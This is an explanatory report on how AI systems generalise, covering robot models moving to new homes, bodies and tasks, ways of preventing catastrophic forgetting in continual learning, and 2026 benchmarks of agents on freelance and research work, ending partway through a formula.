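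So far, the effects have not grown or shrunk steadily with model size, so researchers can't extend a trend to the largest models. In Xu and colleagues' study, the average gain over four benchmarks was 3.5 points for the smallest model, 6.7 for the middle one and 4.2 for the largest. In the harness experiments, the larger model benefited less from variety than the smaller one with one RL method and more with the other.

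Greater size could help or hurt transfer. A larger network has more room to learn new skills without disturbing old ones, as Google's instruction-tuning results suggest, so some of the losses seen in small models may disappear. But part of the transfer in smaller models probably comes from learning to give answers in the right form and to use tools. A frontier model already does both competently, so it can't gain much from learning them again.

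Even for one model, transfer is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then trained it for 150 more, nearly doubling the compute used. The curves predicted its later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning, where the model had to transfer what it had learned. Amodei has observed that performance rises steadily with the logarithm of RL training time. This pattern may therefore hold for the tasks a laboratory trains on but predict performance less well on other tasks.

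The small studies show that the same training can improve one model and harm another, so a laboratory can't assume that results from a competitor's model, or from its own previous one, will apply to its next. They also show that training can raise a model's average score while removing particular abilities. A company would miss those losses if it tested only the domains it was selling the model for. Both effects are worth checking for in models of any size, although the small studies can't show how common they are in larger ones.

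None of these studies measured how many training tasks a model needs to reach a fixed standard in each new profession. That test would bear most directly on the dispute between Patel and Amodei. Leading laboratories already buy tasks from many professions, so they could run it and publish the results.

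## Robots given new homes, tasks and bodies

A model learning office work can practise in thousands of copies of a program at once, but a real robot can practise only as fast as its arms move. The web also has no large archive of motor commands to learn from. Much of the training data comes from people who operate robots by remote control in one home after another. Researchers have tested robot models separately on new homes, new bodies and new tasks, and found that the three differ considerably in difficulty.

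### From camera images to movements

Many general-purpose robots now run on a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, built one called π0.5 for wheeled robots with two arms. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, started from a network already trained on images and text, as DeepMind did with SIMA 2. The robot works in a loop:

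1. The network receives pictures from four cameras, the current positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom".
2. It writes the next step as text, for example "pick up the pillow".
3. A smaller part of the network turns the pictures and this text into one second of movement. The result is 50 sets of 18 or 19 numbers, which give target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a speed for the wheels.
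4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets, and the loop starts again.

In symbols, the network splits the problem into two parts:

$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\; \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ is the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ is the step it writes and $a$ is the movements. Different data can then improve each part. Labelled photographs from the web help the network choose a sensible step, and recordings of other robots help it carry the step out.

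The third step uses a method called *flow matching*. Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.3. During training, a program mixes this value with a random number, such as −0.5, and the network learns to predict the random number minus the right value, which is −0.8. When the robot is working, the network starts from a random number and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference ten times, moving from −0.5 to −0.42 and eventually to 0.3. This is better than predicting an average movement, which could make a robot reach for the middle of a cup when it should grasp the left or the right. With flow matching, different random starting points can lead to different complete grasps.

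### New homes

Black and colleagues trained their model partly on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, including robot arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, laboratory robots of many kinds, and captioned images.

To find out how much each extra home helped, they trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. They gave every version the same number of distinct examples, so those trained on more places had more varied data but not more of it. They then tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed, earning points for each stage it completed.

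The average score generally rose with the number of training places. With 104 places, it was about the same as for a version trained in the test homes themselves, so for these four chores the robot needed almost no data from a new home. The comparison used about 40 attempts per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. The training data included all four chores, so the experiment tested new places but not new tasks.

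The recordings from homes were not enough by themselves. Versions trained only on wheeled robots did much worse, even when their training included the test homes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) shows what each other source contributed when the robot had to find one named object among five and put it away. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
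|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| No web data | 82 | 74 |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67 | 49 |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 57 | 31 |

The robot had to put all the unfamiliar objects, such as a funnel and a pair of safety goggles, into a drawer, but some of the familiar ones into a sink, so the two columns can't be compared fairly. The right-hand column shows that web data helped the robot recognise things it had never handled, and that recordings of other robots helped even more.

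The model still failed with unfamiliar drawer handles, its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was wiping, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. Physical Intelligence stated that π0.5 was meant to work in new settings, not to acquire new skills.

### New bodies

If recordings of one robot help another, laboratories can share the cost of collecting them. In 2023, 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment, which later became part of π0.5's training data. A small model trained on a mixture of these recordings succeeded about 1.5 times as often as the methods that laboratories with little data had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, the mixture did not improve the small model, but it did improve a much larger one. The larger model also let one of Google's robots use skills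 that appeared only in recordings of a different robot. The robot succeeded at these about three times as often as it did with a model trained without the pooled data, and most of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the other robot's recordings.

Twenty-two bodies are too few to show how the benefit grows with their number. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai, Dai and colleagues generated 1,012 bodies in simulation: 348 humanoids, 332 four-legged robots and 332 six-legged ones. The bodies differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees on each leg and how far the joints could bend. The task was always to walk in a commanded direction at a commanded speed.

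Bodies with different numbers of joints need different numbers of commands, so an ordinary network with a fixed set of outputs can't control them all. Ai and colleagues gave their network a description of each joint, including its motor and range of movement, and the joint's current state. The network combines this information into a summary of the whole body, then uses the summary and each joint's description to produce that joint's command.

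The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each body, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors, or roughly 20 processor-hours per body. They then trained the single network to imitate the specialists, which took a week on one faster processor. They held back a fifth of the bodies for testing.

Training on all the bodies instead of 5 percent of them could double the reward on unseen bodies of the same type. For four- and six-legged robots, the improvement levelled off at around 100 bodies. Humanoids kept improving, probably because they fall over more easily and are harder to control. Adding bodies helped more than adding data from a small, fixed set of them. The final network, trained on 817 bodies, controlled two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1, without further training. When the researchers restricted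 one of the Go2's knees by 20 percent, it walked with a stable limp.

Each training body needed its own specialist, much as each simulated control task did for Gato, but an unseen body needed only a description. This is a clear example of training on many bodies producing a system that also handles new ones. The new bodies were an easy test, though, because a program generated every body from one of three basic plans and all of them had to do the same thing.

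Handling objects is harder to transfer between robots than walking. A light robot arm and a heavy one may have to approach the same shirt from different sides. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reported a test of this kind of transfer. The company had recorded people folding laundry with a small two-armed robot. It then told its new model, π0.7, to fold T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table. The training data had no examples of the UR5e arms folding laundry. The model succeeded 80 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

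π0.7 had trained on other tasks with the UR5e arms and on folding with other robots, so only the combination was new. Still, combinations are where a builder can save the most. With 20 robots and 500 tasks there are 10,000 pairs to cover, and a model that could reliably combine what it knew of each robot with what it knew of each task would need data on only a small share of them.

### New tasks

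In November 2026, Korniak and colleagues examined whether practising more tasks makes a robot better at tasks it hasn't practised. They started with the model π0.5 and used reinforcement learning to improve it in simulation. Every task was to pick up a particular object in a particular room. The training sets ranged from one task to 144, with the largest pairing each of 12 objects with each of 12 rooms. Before this training, the model succeeded at about 30 percent of attempts.

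The model made 20 attempts at each task, trained on the results, and repeated this ten times. With 144 tasks, that comes to 28,800 attempts. At a minute each, one real robot would need 20 days without a break, which helps explain why the researchers used simulation. They compared three ways of learning from the attempts:

- *Copying successes.* The model trains on its own successful attempts.
- *Choosing with a critic.* A second network, the critic, learns from successes and failures to estimate how well an action will turn out. The robot model stays the same, but it proposes 32 possible movements each time and the robot makes the one the critic rates highest.
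- *Training with a critic.* The robot model itself trains towards movements that the critic rates highly.

After practice on a single task, the model got worse at picking up objects it had not practised with. As the number of tasks grew, the two methods that used a critic improved its performance on these objects instead. Success rose by up to 58 percentage points for practised objects in new rooms and by up to 39 points for new objects. Copying successful attempts produced much smaller gains, and in one comparison on 64 tasks it left the model 10.6 points worse on new objects than before training.

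Training on one object in up to 16 rooms prepared the model for new rooms but hardly helped with new objects. Training on more objects, each in one room, helped with both. A new room mostly changes the camera image, while a new object often requires a different grasp.

The results for individual objects suggest that training on similar objects helped. When the model used a critic to choose what to do, its success with wine bottles rose from 24 to 44 percent as the training set grew from 64 tasks to 144, adding soap dispensers and salt shakers. Success with forks and knives improved once the training included spatulas. Training the model itself with the critic gave the best average, but that model succeeded with wine bottles only 12 percent of the time, well below the original model.

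Korniak and colleagues also tried a second set of simulated tasks, which differ from one another much more than those in the first. Training on more of these tasks made performance on unpractised tasks fall less, but did not raise it above its level before training. As with RL on office tasks, their method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

The strongest results on real robots came from training on a wider mixture of recordings. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on bad attempts as well as good ones, which would normally teach a model to perform at an average level. To prevent this, the company labelled each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and whether the robot had made a mistake. When the robot is in use, the company asks the model for speed, top quality and no mistakes. It can also give the model a generated picture of how the scene should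 look a few seconds later.

A single π0.7 model matched specialist models that the company had tuned separately for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Gato, by contrast, had become worse at Atari when it was trained on more kinds of task. But π0.7's training data included recordings of the specialist models performing these tasks, so the company had to train those models first.

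Its best-known new task was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses steps, without anyone operating the arms by hand, and the robot could then do the task on its own. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*, success in an early air-fryer experiment rose from 5 to 95 percent after the researchers spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. This took far less work than collecting new recordings, but the 95 percent partly measures a person's skill at finding the right words.

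In August 2026 another start-up, Generalist AI, presented GEN-1.5, a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with that instead. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. The article gives no success rate for learning from one demonstration. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, since a few seconds of video can't teach a robot how to grip.

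### What counts as a new task

Robot researchers often report breadth as a number of tasks, but the number depends heavily on how they name the tasks. "Pick up the apple" and "pick up the orange" have different names but need nearly the same movement. Korniak and colleagues' 144 tasks all consist of picking something up. The Open X-Embodiment collection contains 160,266 tasks by one count and 527 skills by another, or about 300 tasks for each skill.

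Tasks with the same name can also differ. π0.7 had to use a different strategy to fold a shirt on the UR5e arms than on a small robot. If coverage were measured by task names, shirt folding on the UR5e arms would count as already covered.

A better measure would compare a test task with the closest example in training. Korniak and colleagues did this on a small scale by training on either a box or a spatula and testing on a knife. With a critic, the spatula helped more, because its shape calls for a similar grasp. For a model trained on a huge mixture of data, even finding the closest example is difficult. Physical Intelligence searched its data for air fryers and eventually found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with some related recordings in a public collection. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they generally can't quantify how new their test instructions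 are.

They partly got around this by having the robot put dishes in the bin and rubbish in a tub, the reverse of what robots had always done in training. π0.7 did this much better than the company's earlier models. The movements were familiar, but the robot could not succeed by repeating what it had usually done in such a scene, so the test shows that it was following the instruction.

### The remote-control argument

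Patel doubts that training in one skill after another will lead to AGI, and robots are his clearest example. He points out that people can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, with very little practice. The motors, cameras and grippers must therefore be good enough for that work, and the missing piece is a person's ability to learn. A system that learned as people do would not need recordings from "a thousand different homes" to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

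The argument is sound, but only for tasks that an operator can do through the robot's own cameras and grippers. Some cabinets were physically hard for π0.5's robots to open, and the UR5e arms are difficult for even experts to operate because the arms are heavy and their grippers are imprecise.

"Very little practice" also leaves out most of an operator's experience. An adult operator has spent decades handling cups and clothes, and a fairer comparison would set those years beside the robot's training data. Even then, people seem to learn from less. Generalist had collected more than 500,000 hours of physical data by April 2026. A 20-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours, many of them spent sitting still, which is less than a quarter of Generalist's total.

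Wider data has nevertheless narrowed the gap. Patel's figure was a thousand homes, but about a hundred turned out to be enough for π0.5's four chores. In the shirt-folding test, a more direct comparison with people, Physical Intelligence asked the operators who had recorded the original folding data to try the UR5e arms for the first time. The operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, and π0.7 matched their success rate.

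That result covers only first attempts. An operator would probably improve with practice, while π0.7, like SIMA 2, keeps the same weights from one attempt to the next. So the test shows that broad training can replace the experience a person brings to an unfamiliar robot, but it does not test Patel's main point, which is about learning on the job.

The companies' products suggest that adding a task takes less training than it used to, but still takes some. Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 can learn a new task with tens of adjustments to its weights, instead of the hundreds needed before. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that gives other firms access to the company's latest models. The company says these models need less data than earlier ones to adapt to a new use. Customers still begin by uploading recordings from their own robots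 and fine-tuning a model on them.

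## Adding skills to a trained model: forgetting and continual learning

Fine-tuning a robot model on one customer's recordings can make the robot worse at jobs it could already do, because the new training changes weights that the old skills depend on. The same risk arises each time a developer trains a single system on new tasks to widen its range.

A network with three weights, $s$, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the problem. It answers task A with $s + a$ and task B with $s + b$, so both tasks use $s$. The correct answers are 2 for task A and 5 for task B. Training on task A ends with $s = 1$ and $a = 1$, while $b$ is still 0. The network's answer to task B is then 1, which is 4 too low, so training on task B raises $s$ and $b$ by 2 each. This corrects the answer to task B but changes the answer to task A from 2 to 4.

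The network could have solved both tasks if training had left $s$ at 1 and raised $b$ to 4. Training didn't favour that solution, because the data no longer included task A. If both tasks used $s$ alone, and one needed it to be 2 and the other 5, the network would need more weights to solve both. Better training methods can prevent forgetting in the first case but not in the second.

### Early remedies

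In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to a single digit, then to add 2. The network soon lost the ability to add 1 while learning to add 2. They called this catastrophic interference, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the three-weight network, replaying task A would push its answer back down whenever it rose above 2, and training would settle on values that suit both tasks. Replay often works well, but it requires the old data. Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, points out that developers seldom release their pretraining data, so outsiders who want to add Swahili or Urdu to a model can't replay it. Even with the data, replay doesn't always prevent forgetting. DeepMind mixed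 ordinary Gemini data into SIMA 2's game training, and the model's science score still fell by a fifth.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, does without old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

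$L_B$ is the error on the new task. $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value that weight $i$ had after training on the old task, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from it. $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. It is large if a small change to the weight would alter the network's answers a lot. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. In the three-weight network, task A does not use $b$, so $F_b = 0$ and $b$ can move freely. The total is lowest at $s = 1$ and $b = 4$, where both answers are correct.

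DeepMind used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to train one network on ten Atari games in turn. The network learned and kept several games that ordinary training would have overwritten, but it scored lower overall than ten separate networks. The method also gets harder to use as tasks accumulate, since each new task leaves fewer weights that can change without harming performance on earlier ones.

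### RL's Razor

The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct answers in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

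A model trained very gently with either method forgets little, but it also learns little. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and looked at the best retention each method achieved for a given score on the new task. As the new skill improved, the old scores hardly fell with RL but fell substantially with fine-tuning, most of all in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

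Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for something that would predict the amount of forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was how far the model's behaviour on the *new* task had moved from its original behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the new task $\tau$, $y$ a possible answer, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models. A builder can measure it without data from old tasks.

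The researchers tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to judge whether a digit was even or odd. It could answer with any even digit for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one, so "8" was correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing. The KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights accounted for 58 percent at most, even when the researchers scaled each change by its importance to the old task, much as EWC does. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71 percent.

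RL tends to keep this distance small because the model learns from answers it already sometimes gives. Suppose the network, shown a 4, originally answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. RL removes the odd digits and keeps the ratio between the other two, so their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. Fine-tuning on the label "8" moves all the probability to "8". Both networks are now always right, but the RL network has moved by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the fine-tuned one by $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. These figures measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from new behaviour to old, which predicted forgetting almost as well. The researchers proved that, under simplifying conditions, RL ends at the always-correct behaviour closest to the original by this measure.

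Further experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour than on the training method. When the researchers fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels closest to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with RL. Fine-tuning on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. A version of RL that learned only from successes retained old skills about as well as the usual version, while a method that learned from other models' correct and incorrect answers forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

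RL still causes some forgetting. Cheng and colleagues' models got worse in several domains after RL on mathematics, and so did the agents that Liu and colleagues trained in one environment at a time. Liu and colleagues also found that an earlier round of imitation helped protect the domains it covered, but performance dropped in the domains it left out. *RL's Razor* does not explain why a large change on a new task disrupts old ones, and its experiments did not include frontier-size models. The principle also helps least when a new skill requires behaviour unlike anything the model already does, because even the closest solution is then far from the current model.

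### Self-distillation

RL needs a grader, and for many skills the only thing available is a set of expert examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, showed how a model can learn from such examples while still training on its own answers:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A second copy of the model receives the same question along with an expert's answer.
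3. At each word of the first copy's answer, a program compares how probable the two copies consider each possible next word.
4. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's.

The second copy acts as a teacher, which works because language models learn well from examples in a prompt. On a test of choosing software tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 42 percent of the time alone and 100 percent of the time with a suitable demonstration. The teacher also behaved more like the original model than a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations did, differing from it by only about half as much.

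Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, the model improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pretraining ended. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the new facts without mentioning them.

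| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Giving the model the right article each time | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning and used 2.5 times as much computing. It depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt, so a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with fine-tuning. On chemistry, its advantage over fine-tuning grew from four points at 7 billion parameters to seven at 14 billion. Models trained with self-distillation still forgot some of what they had learned earlier.

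In July 2026, Kaur, Ri and colleagues reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that on-policy self-distillation can damage models that reason at length before answering. They trained five such models on mathematics, showing the teacher a full solution, and all five got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent. A teacher that has the solution has little reason to reconsider a step, so training made words such as "wait" and "maybe" less likely, and the models checked and corrected themselves less often. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage, and one model kept its score when the researchers switched off its long reasoning during training.

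Results also vary between laboratories. Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation lowered Qwen3-8B's average on three mathematics contests from 63.5 to 57.8 percent. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 61.4 to 63.0 percent for the same model on the same contests. The outcome evidently depends on training details, so a builder can't assume that self-distillation is safe for a new model.

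### Learning during "sleep"

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose that a model alternate between taking in new material and a "sleep" phase that stores it permanently. Parts of their model, Hope, update at different rates. During sleep, the model activates some unused weights, and the smaller version without them teaches the larger one what it has recently learned. This extra capacity for new knowledge could help with the second kind of forgetting, where the existing weights can't serve every task. In a second stage, "dreaming", the model generates its own practice material, and training rewards material that improves its performance.

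The most relevant test had models translate into English from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not learned in pretraining. When an ordinary model received material on both languages in sequence, its translations fell back almost to the level it had before seeing any. Fine-tuning also caused severe forgetting of at least one language. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

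Storing facts was harder. The researchers trained a model on 200 passages and then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. Its accuracy rose from 31.9 to 46.2 percent.

These are among the strongest results of 2026 for learning in the weights, but they come from research models. In late October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static". The learning features in products work outside the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as using memories (stored notes) and skills (reusable procedures).

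### Ways around the problem

A developer can avoid sequential training by retraining on old and new domains together. This widens the single system's competence, and training on new domains can still improve performance on old ones. The main drawback is the amount of training. If every domain takes one unit of training and the developer retrains from the start after each addition, reaching a hundred domains takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$ units, compared with 100 for a system that could learn each domain once. Developers reduce this total by adding many domains at a time, but users then have to wait for the next version.

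Another option is to freeze the model and train a small set of add-on weights. The most common method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kumar added languages this way, placing the add-ons only in some of the first and last layers because he thought those layers translate into and out of the language, while the middle ones reason in English. This placement gave the best overall balance between keeping old languages and learning new ones.

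If the developer trains a separate add-on for each skill and uses one at a time, the original model forgets nothing. But training one add-on can't improve the others, and something has to choose the right add-on for each task. The product can do more, but it is a shared base with a collection of specialists, which is closer to Drexler's services than to a single system that learns a widening range of tasks.

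Written memory leaves the weights alone altogether. A model with good notes can do jobs that it couldn't do before, so the system made up of model and notes has become more competent, while a copy without the notes has gained nothing. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much current systems gain from experience. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with disguised column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It should need fewer searches as it learns these conventions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of the old lessons become wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without its history and calculated

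$$g = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The best gain was 25.4 percent, so a system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would reach about 55 with it.

That result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input. When the same model kept only written notes, it gained 18.2 percent. A more elaborate memory system running GPT-5.4 gained 8.6 percent and cost the most. Agents often drew false general lessons or kept notes after the facts had changed. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights.

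The professional tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are longer. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. Even with feedback and one chance to revise, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed 23.3 percent of the sequences. These scores reflect both learning and existing ability, since an agent may fail an assignment simply because it is hard.

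The fourth alternative is to make the input long enough to hold everything the model has experienced. Asawa and colleagues' results support this over note-taking, as does GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 when the setup preserved its reasoning instead of only its notes. But the input would have to be very long to hold months of experience. Someone who read at 250 words a minute for 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, would take in 15 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens. As with notes, only the copy of the model with that input gains the ability, and it loses the ability when the input is removed.

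### Whether AGI requires continual learning

Patel predicted in December 2025 that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would count as progress. He expected the human-level form to take another 5 to 10 years. He compared continual learning with learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 made useful in 2020 and later models kept improving. He also imagined many copies of a model learning in different jobs and then merging what they learned.

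The first prediction was partly right. Google did present its sleep method as continual learning, but only as research, and the products that keep memories do not train the model as it works. It is too early to judge the second prediction. Self-distillation and sleep could eventually support the merging Patel described, but the experiments so far taught a single model a few things, one after another.

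In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that continual learning may not be necessary. He thought that broad training and learning within the input might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there. He said that a million tokens can hold days or weeks of human learning, and that making inputs longer is an engineering problem. He also thought there was a good chance that the field would solve continual learning within a year or two.

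Amodei's main evidence was programming. A new employee may need months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it as part of its input, and Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among users' main complaints. Patel replied that programming is unusual because most of what a worker needs to know is written in the code. He gave the example of a video editor who learns his taste and his audience's over six months. Amodei answered that a model could study past interviews, earlier edits and viewers' reactions, and ask questions.

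They disagree mainly about how much of the knowledge a job requires has been written down or could be explained. If most of it can be supplied to the model, a long input may be enough. If employees learn the job mainly through trial and correction, the model has to draw the right lessons from its history, and Asawa and colleagues found that current systems do this poorly.

Events since February support Amodei's view for short periods of learning. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar game very well when its earlier reasoning stays available, though a game does not test learning over six months in a job. OpenAI announced that the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence. The low scores on the professional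 sequences support Patel's view, though the Codex results there are for GPT-5.6, which is older than GPT-6 Astra.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that language models learn to imitate what people write, when they should be learning from the consequences of their own actions. In conversation with Amodei, Patel paraphrased Sutton as saying that the need for so much data and so many custom environments is a sign that current models lack the core of human learning. If Sutton is right, adding memory or another round of training will not fix the underlying problem.

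Self-distillation and sleep are evidence against the strongest form of this view, because both let a pretrained model learn new things in sequence and keep them. But both rely on what the model learned in pretraining. Self-distillation works only if the model can already learn from a demonstration in its prompt, so it does not show how a system could learn efficiently from the start.

Sutton also has experimental evidence that networks can gradually become worse at learning new tasks, a separate problem from forgetting. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-classification tasks in a row. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Restarting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the decline. The 2026 experiments used two languages and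 three skills, far too few for such a loss to appear.

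## How wide the competence of 2026 systems is

Even if models learn little on the job, earlier training may have made them competent at a wide range of work. Tests that cover many kinds of work give very uneven results. GPT-6 Astra got an almost perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 but completed only about a fifth of a set of freelance projects to a professional's standard.

### Freelance projects

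*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for money. The projects come from 23 of the job categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and include product animations, architectural drawings, browser games and interactive charts. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers left out work that required conversations with the client or cooperation within a team, so the index covers only part of what freelancers do.

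No program can reliably grade a product animation, so people do the judging:

1. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and produces its own finished files.
2. An evaluator compares these with the freelancer's finished files.
3. The evaluator decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.
4. Three evaluators judge each project this way, and the majority decides.

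The main score gives no partial credit, so an agent that does nine-tenths of a project well gets the same zero as one that returns an empty file.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, succeeded on 99 (41.3 percent). The same page gives 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 (the previous version), 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and 20.8 percent, or one project fewer than Opus 5.5, for GPT-6 Astra.

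In 2025 the few successes were mostly in audio editing, advertisements and logos, report writing, and code for interactive charts. About 46 percent of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality and about 36 percent were incomplete. Some were inconsistent; for example, a house changed shape from one picture to the next.

A breakdown of the newer scores by type of project would be hard to interpret, because each category has only about ten projects. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent in a category could easily pass two of its ten projects, or six. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, hardware and animation, all of which are relevant to the index. Fable 5.2 also improved far less over Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, than it did on the index. Both facts are consistent with a gain concentrated in design, hardware and animation, but they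 don't show whether Anthropic trained for these jobs directly. Most of the projects are secret, but anyone can see which kinds of work the index covers and buy similar training tasks.

The 41.3 percent figure also makes the agent look further from human level than it is, because evaluators compare its work with that of the one freelancer who did the job. A second competent freelancer would sometimes lose that comparison too. Researchers could measure the human score by hiring a second freelancer for some of the projects.

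### One occupation: AI research at OpenAI

The freelance projects come from many occupations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead examines how well the company's coding agents do the work of its own researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that agents completed 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

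These rates can be compared roughly with a standard measure of task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, defines a model's *50 percent time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers timed experts on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve equivalent to

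$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

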